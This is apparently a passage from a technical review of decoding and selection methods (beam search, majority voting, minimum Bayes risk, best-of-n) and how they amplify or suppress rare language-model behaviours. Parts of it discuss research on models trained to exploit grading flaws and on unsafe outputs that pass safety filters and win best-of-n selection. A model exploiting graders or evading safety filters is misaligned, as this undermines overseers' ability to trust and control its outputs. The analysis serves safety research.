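These experiments used specialised translation systems, most of them from before 2021. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for exact modes in LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and in Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. Out of 1,000 prompts, the mode was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. The rate was lower for the two instruction-tuned models because their training examples always contained a full response. Most of their empty modes came from open-ended questions, which have many possible answers, and their non-empty modes were often good.

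Some of the other modes were also stock outputs. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most probable answer was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt.

Ordinary beam search seems to harm instruction-tuned models less than the exact modes might suggest. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama2-7B with its chat version, using beam widths of 4 and 8 and reporting the better setting for each task. The chat model scored higher with beam search than with greedy decoding on all 12 tests, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 24.8% to 28.8%. With beam search, the original model scored more than five points lower than with greedy decoding on one of the two summarisation tests and nearly three points lower on the other. It also repeated itself much more than the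 chat model in open-ended writing under both methods.

Shi and colleagues also found that the chat model's next-token probabilities were far more concentrated. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.52 when the model wrote news text, compared with 2.37 for the original model. Lower entropy means that common behaviours have fewer likely wordings, so a rare behaviour needs a higher probability to become the mode. This effect is weaker if instruction training also makes the wording of the rare behaviour more uniform, as may happen with refusals.

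Other tests found less benefit from beam search. On 805 instruction-following prompts in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), plain beam search did not consistently improve on direct sampling for Llama-2-70b-chat with a beam width of 4 or Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a width of 16. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that quality fell rapidly as the number of beams increased, but its beam search ranked candidates by a score designed to reflect preference training rather than by plain probability.

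In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) applied beam search to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. At width 4, each of four partial solutions produced four possible next steps, and the search kept the four highest-scoring of the 16. Compared with taking one sample per step, scoring by the model's own average token probability left accuracy on 5,975 questions flat for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.9 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scoring with a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps raised accuracy for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

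Their explanation is about errors in the score, not the number of wordings. If one candidate is correct and $n-1$ are wrong, and random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects every score, the highest-scoring wrong candidate gains an advantage of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

from luck alone. With 16 candidates, the correct one has to be better by about $2.3\sigma$ to stay ahead on average. A wider search therefore helps only when the score is accurate enough, and a model's own probability may not be.

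Apart from the exact modes of Alpaca and Guanaco, these results for instruction-tuned models concern answer quality, not how often a particular behaviour occurs at each beam width. Alpaca's placeholder is the closest counterpart to the copied translations, because this fixed text was the most probable answer to nearly 5% of prompts.

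## Majority voting and selection by likelihood

Majority voting compares only final answers, so a behaviour with one fixed wording loses the advantage it has under beam search. A hundred differently worded solutions that all end in "42" count as a hundred votes for 42. In the ten-split example, beam search at width 9 always returns the rare behaviour, which sampling produces 10% of the time. A majority vote among five samples, each labelled rare or common, returns it less than 1% of the time.

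### Voting between two answers

Suppose each sample gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise, and the number of samples $n$ is odd. A wins if it gets more than half of the votes, so its decoded rate is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

$$P_{\text{vote}}(A) = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For $n = 5$ and $p = 0.3$, the chances of exactly three, four and five votes are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to 0.163.

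| Sampled rate | $n = 3$ | $n = 5$ | $n = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.00003 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.213 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.787 |

When A's sampled rate $p$ is small, nearly all of its wins are bare majorities, and with five samples its decoded rate is roughly $10p^3$. Cutting the sampled rate to a tenth therefore cuts the decoded rate almost a thousandfold. An answer with a sampled rate of 40% is much harder to remove, and still wins about a fifth of majority votes over 15 samples.

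In majority voting, more samples push the decoded rate towards 0 if $p$ is below one half and towards 1 if it is above. Greedy decoding has the same threshold for a behaviour that depends on one token, but voting applies the threshold to the total probability of an answer, summed over all the ways of reaching it.

Researchers often draw the samples at a temperature below 1, which makes rare answers even rarer. If the choice depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.7 lowers an answer's probability from 10% to 4.2%, and a vote among five samples then lowers it to about 0.07%.

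### Rivals that split the vote

Majority voting selects the most common answer, so an answer with a probability well below one half can win if the remaining votes are split among several others. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) give the example, in *Compute Aligned Training*, of an answer with probability 0.35 whose strongest rival has probability 0.1. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) note in *Majority of the Bests* that, with enough samples, the vote returns the most probable final answer, whatever its probability.

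Suppose one answer is sampled 30% of the time and seven others 10% each. With five samples and ties broken at random, the leading answer wins the vote 43% of the time, compared with 16% if the other 70% all went to a single answer. Ousherovitch and Tewari approximate such cases by replacing the lower limit of the sum with a fixed number of votes $k$. With $k = 2$, this gives 47%, fairly close to 43%.

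The result therefore depends on how the program groups the samples. Suppose the 30% answer is a refusal and the other seven are different numbers. If the program counts only "refused" and "answered", the vote returns a refusal 16% of the time. If it counts each number separately, the rate is 43%. Some programs discard samples without a usable final answer, as in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). Under that rule, a user would see a refusal only if all five samples refused, which happens 0.2% of the time.

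Discarding refusals can also amplify a rare behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt in 90% of samples and answers it in 10%, a five-sample vote that ignores refusals returns an answer 41% of the time.

### Ranking samples by log-probability

Another way to choose among $n$ samples is to return the one the model gives the highest probability. Programs usually compare log-probabilities, summed over the tokens and often divided by length.

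This brings back the advantage of a fixed wording. Suppose a rare behaviour has a single wording with probability $p$, and every wording of the common behaviour is less probable than that. The rare output then wins whenever it appears among the samples, so its decoded rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A behaviour with a sampled rate of 10% has a decoded rate of 41% with five samples. A sampled rate of 1% becomes 4.9% with five samples and 15% with 16. Majority voting on the same five samples would instead reduce the 10% rate to 0.86%.

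The method can only return a text that the model has sampled, so the decoded rate is at most $n$ times the sampled rate. An output with a probability of one in a trillion may be the mode, but ranking 16 samples will almost never return it.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests. If a model splits the right answer's probability between "computer" and "PC", and only "computer" is on the list, a wrong option can have a higher probability than the right one. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot happen if the total probability of all texts outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Long answers rarely meet that condition, because a short list of them holds almost none of the probability.

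Dividing by length doesn't remove the preference for stock phrases. If $n$ next tokens are equally plausible, each has a probability of only $1/n$, so a text with few plausible alternatives at each step has a higher average probability per token. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, tested this with a dialogue model. They mixed each genuine human reply with 50 generic sentences, such as "What do you do for a living?", chosen without looking at the conversation. Ranked by the model's score, the genuine reply came 44.7th out of 51 on average, far worse than random ordering would give. They warn that this may cause poor text in chatbots that sample several replies and return the most probable one.

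Ranking by probability also does worse than voting on problems with a definite answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using a version of GPT-3 and the same number of samples for each. Ranking improved accuracy, but by much less than voting did.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 74.4% with an ordinary majority vote among 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability of the whole output reduced the score to 59.9%, not far above the 56.5% from greedy decoding. The probabilities of whole outputs vary enormously, so a few samples probably decided most of the weighted votes. Weighting by average token probability gave 74.1%, because the averages were nearly equal and each sample counted for about one vote.

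### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Essays and translations have no final answers to count. Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends voting to such texts by returning the sample that is most similar, on average, to the others. If $G(y', y)$ measures the similarity of two outputs, the method chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} G(y', y_j)$$

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) shows that this formula includes majority voting as a special case. If $G$ is 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the method chooses an output with the most common answer. If $G$ is 1 only when the two texts are identical, the method returns the most probable text, given enough samples. A handful of long samples will usually all be different, so exact matching produces a tie. Ranking the samples by the model's log-probability for each text avoids the tie.

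A simple case shows how the choice of $G$ affects a rare behaviour. Suppose the rare behaviour has one wording and a sampled rate of $p$. Two outputs that show the common behaviour have an average similarity of $s$, and a rare output has no similarity to a common one. The rare output then has an average similarity of about $p$ to the samples, and a typical common output has about $(1-p)s$. With many samples, the rare output wins if

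$$p > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

| What the similarity measure compares | $s$ | Sampled rate at which the rare behaviour starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, with all common outputs agreeing | 1 | 50% |
| Wording, with much overlap | 0.5 | 33% |
| Wording, with little overlap | 0.1 | 9% |
| Whole texts, with 1,024 common wordings | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |

Exact matching therefore selects a behaviour sampled 10% of the time, while majority voting does not. A measure of overlap selects it only if the more common outputs overlap very little with one another.

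Translations of the same sentence usually share many words, so minimum Bayes risk decoding should suppress the copied sentences that beam search amplified. Müller and Sennrich confirmed this in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) by adding copies to training data at rates from 0.1% to 50%. When about 10% of training examples were copies, beam search with a width of 5 produced about 50% copies, while minimum Bayes risk decoding with 100 samples produced fewer than 10%. They acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since developers can easily remove copies from a data set.

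Faults in the similarity measure still affect the method's output. Müller and Sennrich found that the method used common words too often and rare words too seldom, though less so than beam search. A rare word appears in few of the samples, so a translation that contains it overlaps less with the rest. Translations were also too short with some measures and too long with others. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study in which COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, led to more errors in names and numbers because it was insensitive to such errors. If a harmful answer differs from a safe one only in the size of a dose, a measure like this may hardly distinguish them, and the rate of harmful answers after decoding could stay close to the rate among the samples.

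### When errors scatter

The usual argument for majority voting is that many lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones. The correct answer can then win with far less than half of the votes, just as an answer with 30% of the votes wins when seven others split the rest evenly.

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on problems including one about a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, PaLM-540B answered 40 miles under greedy decoding. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45. Majority voting raised accuracy on GSM8K for every model they tested, from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA-137B and from 4.1% to 7.3% for the much smaller UL2-20B.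 Answers with a larger share of the votes were also more often correct.

### Correct answers in the minority

Majority voting removes a rare correct answer as readily as a rare mistake. Bahuguna measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna then compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64 samples.

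| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Average accuracy rose even though accuracy fell on most questions, because the gains were larger than the losses. If the correct answer has a sampled rate of 20% and another answer leads, a majority vote over many samples lowers accuracy on that question by 20 points. If the correct answer leads with 35%, the vote raises accuracy by 65 points. Llama-3-8B is weaker evidence, since random guessing would score 25%. The test is also poorly suited to voting, because the wrong options are designed to be plausible and there are only three of them, so errors can't spread across many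 answers.

Strong agreement among samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer here. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed on an answer, it was correct on only 52.5% of questions, and for Llama on 28.6%. The model's confidence was no better a guide to which sample to trust. In Qwen samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the odds in favour of the sample's own option were still typically about 780 million to one or higher. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than incorrect ones to show such confidence.

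Larger models can repeat their mistakes too. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers were at least 80% consistent when the researchers reworded the question. The test varied the wording instead of drawing repeated samples, but majority voting is unlikely to correct errors this stable.

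Ma and Zhang tested how many wrong votes better selection could correct. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took a vote among 16 responses. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time. In the other 57% of wrong votes, selecting from the samples could not have helped, even with a perfect reward model.

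They then allowed eight further attempts to overturn the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when seven or eight attempts had to agree. Programs that the model wrote and a computer ran were more useful. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. When five had to agree, they corrected 2.8 but overturned 0.7 correct ones. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100, but using that model alone generally worked about as well or better.

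Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to read eight solutions and write a final answer, rewarding it when that answer was correct. They trained it on every set of solutions in which the most frequent answer was wrong and a smaller number in which it was right. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, single solutions by Qwen3-1.7B were correct 35.7% of the time. Majority voting raised accuracy to 45.9%, and the trained model raised it to 50.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 61.4% of cases.

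The trained model outperformed voting most when the leading answer had few votes, and did about as well as voting when that answer had many. Some of the gain may come from new answers, since the model can combine or correct solutions as well as choose between them. With solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the model's advantage over voting on the same contest shrank to one percentage point (79.7% compared with 78.7%).

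## Best-of-n selection with a reward model

In best-of-n selection, a reward model scores each output separately, so the number of similar samples doesn't affect an output's score. Best-of-n can therefore return a correct answer that appears in only a few samples, which majority voting would discard. It can also return a rare harmful answer if that answer gets a high score.

### The best-of-n distribution

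Suppose a program draws $n$ independent samples for a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one sample scores $s$ or less, and $F^-(s)$ the probability that it scores less than $s$. All $n$ samples score $s$ or less with probability $F(s)^n$, and all score less than $s$ with probability $F^-(s)^n$. The highest score is therefore $s$ with probability $F(s)^n - F^-(s)^n$.

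Because ties break at random, a winner with score $s$ is an ordinary random draw from all outputs with that score. Best-of-n changes how often each score appears but leaves the mixture of outputs at each score alone. If the reference model gives an output $y$ with score $s$ the probability $P(y)$, best-of-n returns it with probability

$$P_n(y) = P(y)\,\frac{F(s)^n - F^-(s)^n}{F(s) - F^-(s)}$$

When no two outputs share a score, the denominator equals $P(y)$ and the formula reduces to $F(s)^n - F^-(s)^n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this version.

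The fraction is also equal to a sum of $n$ terms:

$$\frac{P_n(y)}{P(y)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} F(s)^{\,n-1-i}\,F^-(s)^{\,i}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so no output can become more than $n$ times as probable. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same limit by splitting the sum into a penalty, $F(s)^{n-1}$, and a correction factor between 1 and $n$. The penalty can shrink exponentially as $n$ grows, while the correction factor grows at most linearly. Best-of-n can therefore lower the probability of low-scoring outputs by a much larger factor than it can raise the probability of high-scoring ones. If $n = 16$ and there are many outputs, each individually improbable, the outputs in the top 17% of scores become more probable and the rest become less probable. An output with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less probable.

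The $n$-fold limit also applies to behaviours, since a behaviour's probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws.

Researchers often measure the total effect of selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. Many papers took this divergence to be exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the $n$ samples almost certainly all differ. Their proof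 assumes that no two outputs have the same score, but the bound also holds with random tie-breaking, because outputs with equal scores can be treated as a single outcome.

This limit only loosely constrains how frequent any one rare behaviour can become. At $n = 16$ it is about 1.84, which alone would allow a behaviour sampled 1% of the time to reach 55%. The true maximum is about 15%, as the next calculation shows.

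### Three cases

Suppose a behaviour has a sampled rate of $p$. If outputs with the behaviour have the same score distribution as other outputs, the decoded rate stays at $p$. If they always score higher, the decoded rate is $1 - (1-p)^n$. This is also the rate for a rare fixed wording when a program ranks samples by log-probability. If outputs with the behaviour always score lower, the behaviour appears only when all $n$ samples show it, so the decoded rate is $p^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 16$, the three rates are 1%, 14.9% and $10^{-32}$.

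With any scorer, the probability that best-of-n returns a behaviour lies between the probability that all n samples show it and the probability that at least one does, because best-of-n can't avoid a behaviour that every sample shows or return one that none of them show.

The table gives the decoded rate at $n = 16$, with its ratio to the sampled rate in brackets.

| Sampled rate | Always scores highest | Always scores lowest |
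|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0159 (15.9) | $10^{-48}$ ($10^{-45}$) |
| 0.01 | 0.149 (14.9) | $10^{-32}$ ($10^{-30}$) |
| 0.1 | 0.815 (8.1) | $10^{-16}$ ($10^{-15}$) |
| 0.5 | 0.99998 (2.0) | 0.000015 (0.00003) |
| 0.9 | 1.000 (1.1) | 0.185 (0.21) |

If the score does not depend on the behaviour, the ratio is 1 for every $p$. If the behaviour always scores highest, the ratio is close to $n$ when $p$ is small and falls to 1 as $p$ rises. If it always scores lowest, the ratio is $p^{n-1}$, which is close to 0 when $p$ is small and rises to 1 as $p$ does. Rare behaviours therefore have the largest proportional changes in both directions. At $n = 16$, the largest increase in percentage points is from a sampled rate of about 17% to 95%.

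If a rare behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of samples and always scores highest, best-of-$n$ selection returns it more than half the time once $n$ is larger than about $0.7/p$. When $p$ is 1%, this takes 69 samples.

### How the behaviour's rate varies with the score

Real reward models rarely separate two behaviours completely. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of outputs with score $s$ that show the behaviour being studied. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses this function to predict how selection changes the rate of misaligned outputs. By Proposition 3.2, if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, best-of-n amplifies misalignment, and adding samples never lowers the rate among selected outputs. Both effects reverse if $\eta$ never rises as the score rises.

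The proof compares the score of one sample, $S$, with the highest of $n$ scores, $S_{\max}$. The highest score is at or below any given value $t$ with probability $F(t)^n$, which is no greater than $F(t)$. Taking the maximum therefore shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards. Since selection does not change the mixture of outputs at each score, the sampled and decoded rates are both averages of the same function:

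$$p = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S)], \qquad P_n(B) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$$

If $\eta$ never falls, moving the scores up cannot lower its average.

The proposition is slightly too strong in stating that the decoded rate is strictly higher than the sampled rate. A constant $\eta$ never falls, but it leaves the rate unchanged. The full theorem in the paper's appendix establishes only that the decoded rate is at least as high. A corollary adds conditions for a strict increase, mainly that $\eta$ rises over scores that occur.

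A bigger problem is that the "only if" part of the proposition's title is false. According to the title, selection amplifies misalignment "iff" (if and only if) higher scores imply more misalignment, although the heading of the same section describes this condition as sufficient.

### A rate that falls and then rises

Suppose the common behaviour always scores 1. The rare behaviour appears in 1% of samples, scoring 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A sample therefore scores 0 with probability 0.009, 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.001. Every output that scores 0 or 2 shows the rare behaviour, and no output that scores 1 does, so $\eta$ falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1 as the score increases.

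Best-of-n returns the rare behaviour if at least one sample scores 2 or if all $n$ score 0:

$$P_n(B) = 1 - 0.999^n + 0.009^n$$

| $n$ | Decoded rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.00996 |
| 11 | 0.0109 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |

With two samples, selection removes most of the rare outputs because they usually score 0. The chance of drawing a rare output that scores 2 grows with $n$, and from $n = 11$ best-of-n amplifies the behaviour. This happens even though $\eta$ falls over part of its range, which contradicts the "only if" claim. A developer who tested this system with 4 samples would find a rate of 0.4% and might conclude that selection made the model safer, but with 64 samples the rate would be 6.2%.

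The claim would still be false if it required amplification at every $n$. Suppose four scores are equally likely, and the behaviour's rates $\eta$, from the lowest score to the highest, are 10%, 0%, 50% and 90%. Although $\eta$ falls from the lowest score to the second, the decoded rate rises with every added sample, from 37.5% at $n = 1$ to 55.6% at $n = 2$, and approaches 90% as $n$ grows.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the curve of average true reward against $n$ has no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against the score. If the true reward is 1 for outputs that show a behaviour and 0 for the rest, this means that the decoded rate has no more turning points than $\eta$. A monotonic $\eta$ therefore gives a monotonic decoded rate, as in Proposition 3.2. In the first example, $\eta$ and the decoded rate each turn once. In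 the second, averaging over scores removes the turn. The theorem assumes continuous scores, but adding a tiny random amount to each score makes them continuous and has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

Gui and colleagues also show which scores most affect the result at a given $n$. If $u$ is an output's rank among all possible outputs, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. At $n = 64$, about half of winners come from the top 1% of scores. Changing $\eta$ only within the top share $\delta$ of scores can change the decoded rate by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$, so a problem confined to the top 0.1% is hard to detect until $n$ approaches 1,000. This bound limits the absolute change, and even a small absolute change can be important for a behaviour that is already rare. In the first example, amplification began at $n = 11$.

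Africa and Mani estimated $\eta$ for models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, by sorting outputs into ten groups by score. In most cases, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were graded did so in 47% to 56% of its outputs, depending on the score group. When $\eta$ varies this little with score, selection should have little effect on how often the model misbehaves. Africa and Mani conclude that selection wasn't the main cause of the larger changes in their separate training experiments.

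Ten groups are too few to rule out a reversal for a rare behaviour. In the example above, the behaviour would appear in 9% of outputs in the lowest group, 1% in the highest and none in the other eight. The overall trend would suggest suppression, and the outputs that eventually dominate would appear only as a slight rise in the top group.

### Unsafe outputs that pass a filter

A reward model may score helpfulness well but safety badly, so some systems first reject the outputs that a safety filter flags and then apply best-of-n to the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that best-of-n can then amplify the filter's mistakes. The paper defines "safety hacking" as selecting an unsafe output that passed the filter.

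In the simplest case, 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe output. Best-of-n then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter is very accurate on average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs is unsafe but accepted, and those outputs score highest, about $3/\varepsilon$ samples give a 95% chance of returning one.

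Wachi and colleagues also simulated a case in which unsafe outputs usually score lower than safe ones. The filter rejected 60% of samples, while 39% were safe and 1% were unsafe but passed the filter. Safe outputs had a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unsafe outputs that passed had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The rate of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

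This simulation resembles the reversal example, because unsafe outputs are concentrated at both ends of the score range. Calculating from these figures, a reward model choosing between two accepted outputs would select an unsafe one about 1.4% of the time, although 2.5% of accepted outputs are unsafe. Selection therefore reduces the unsafe rate when there are few samples, but with many samples the most extreme scores come almost entirely from unsafe outputs, because their scores vary more.

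Wachi and colleagues then tested real models, drawing 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from standard sets of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, labelled the selected responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
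| Unsafe selections, $n = 1$ | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe selections, $n = 256$ | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response passed the filter, $n = 256$ | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored every safe one, $n = 256$ | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the responses. With Beaver, the rate rose even though fewer prompts had no safe response left. The safety labels come from another imperfect model, and 9.1% is an average over prompts that may have had very different rates. The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is far smaller than the theoretical maximum. The experiment shows that best-of-n can make the same unsafe responses more or less common, depending on the reward model, but not that it makes one-in-a-hundred harmful answers common. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the Llama Guard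 filter with ShieldGemma, unsafe selections still became more common with more samples, but the increase was smaller.

### Wrong answers with high scores

Researchers can see whether best-of-n has started to favour errors by testing it on problems with known answers. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, stored 512 responses from each of three models to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. As $n$ grew, the average score of the selected response kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell for all three models.

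Such declines are not universal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using public data with 32 responses per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all occurred in code generation. However, the data do not cover $n$ above 32.

In a separate test, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline with $n$ for any of them. When a reward model called Tulu saw only the answers to one of the sets, MATH-500, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ instead of $n = 64$ and fell 6.0 percentage points from that peak by $n = 256$. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 points less often than average, whereas with the question included they had been correct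 5.4 points more often. With a masked question in the input, accuracy did not decline significantly. The missing information alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the unusual input format probably contributed.

### Which scoring errors cause a decline

Whether random error in the scores makes large $n$ harmful depends on the tails of the error distribution. Gui and colleagues model a score as the true reward plus an independent error, and assume that the true reward has a finite range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, more samples never reduce the average true reward. With the somewhat heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, the average true reward rises to a plateau. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's $t$ distribution, extreme scores at large $n$ are due almost entirely to extreme errors, and the average true reward returns to that of a single random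 sample.

The result changes if some outputs have more variable errors than others. With enough samples, best-of-n selects the outputs with the most variable scores, even if their true reward is low. It can then do worse than random selection even if the errors are normally distributed, as in the safety simulation. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues where best-of-n failed, the scores still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time, so good average accuracy does not rule out failure among the highest-scoring outputs.

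Dalal and colleagues, whose beam search over reasoning steps lowered accuracy for two models when the score was the model's own token probability, derive a maximum useful number of candidates. If the correct step is better than the wrong ones by $\Delta$ and the scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

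When $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this gives fewer than 3 candidates.

This result is compatible with the finding that normally distributed errors never make best-of-n worse, because their assumptions differ. Dalal and colleagues assume exactly one correct candidate however many there are, so a larger pool contains a smaller share of correct candidates. With independent samples from one model, the share stays the same on average. A candidate with a higher score is then always more likely to be correct, and Proposition 3.2 implies that more samples cannot hurt. Dalal and colleagues describe their assumption as the hardest case and the limit as conservative.

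Random errors of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in accuracy after a single round of selection. The losses in their experiments more likely occurred because some wrong steps systematically score too high, perhaps because they are fluent or predictable. Beam search also repeats the selection at every step, so an early mistake limits what later steps can recover.

### Limiting the number of samples

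Best-of-$n$ selection can make a behaviour at most $n$ times as common, so a smaller $n$ limits the damage from any scoring error. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true reward at each $n$ from logged responses and their score ranks, without using the model's token probabilities. One of their rules chooses the $n$ with the highest estimated reward. A more cautious rule chooses the $n$ with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, and returns to $n = 1$ if no bound is positive. With enough data, the cautious rule is very unlikely to lower the average reward.

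An average can improve while a rare harmful behaviour becomes more common. If the reward measures only accuracy, either rule may allow an $n$ that raises accuracy by five points but also raises the rate of harmful advice from 1% to 3%. To prevent this, a developer has to include harmful advice in the reward or test for it separately.

Gui and colleagues propose limiting $n$ only where the highest scores look unreliable. They take half of the data for a task and check whether the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 are correct less often than average. If so, they choose a limit and test it on the other half. This check and the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help. The check could still miss a rare behaviour. A problem confined to the top 0.1% of scores would seldom appear among the top four responses, and it can change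 the result at $n = 32$ by at most 3.2 percentage points.

### Regularised selection

Other methods keep a large $n$ but select less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues first clip the scores to a fixed range, from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$. They then multiply the probability of each output that passes the filter by

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the clipped score, $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is, and $\lambda$ is the value that makes the average weight equal to 1. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ get a weight of zero, so the method can still eliminate a rare behaviour whose outputs score low.

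It also limits amplification. For the average weight to be 1, $\lambda$ can be no lower than $R_{\min} - \beta$, so the largest possible weight is

$$1 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\beta}$$

If the scores span 4 units and $\beta$ is 1, no output can become more than five times as probable, however many samples the program draws. A behaviour that makes up 1% of accepted outputs can therefore rise to at most 5%. Ordinary best-of-n with 256 accepted samples would return that behaviour 92% of the time if it always scored highest.

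In language-model tests with the Beaver reward model, this regularised method kept the rate of unsafe selections closer to that of a random choice among accepted responses. With Skywork, it selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at $n = 256$, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Regularisation weakens the reward model's influence whether its scores are right or wrong. When the reward model scores safe outputs higher, regularisation therefore makes unsafe selections more common. It also cannot identify unsafe outputs that the filter has missed.

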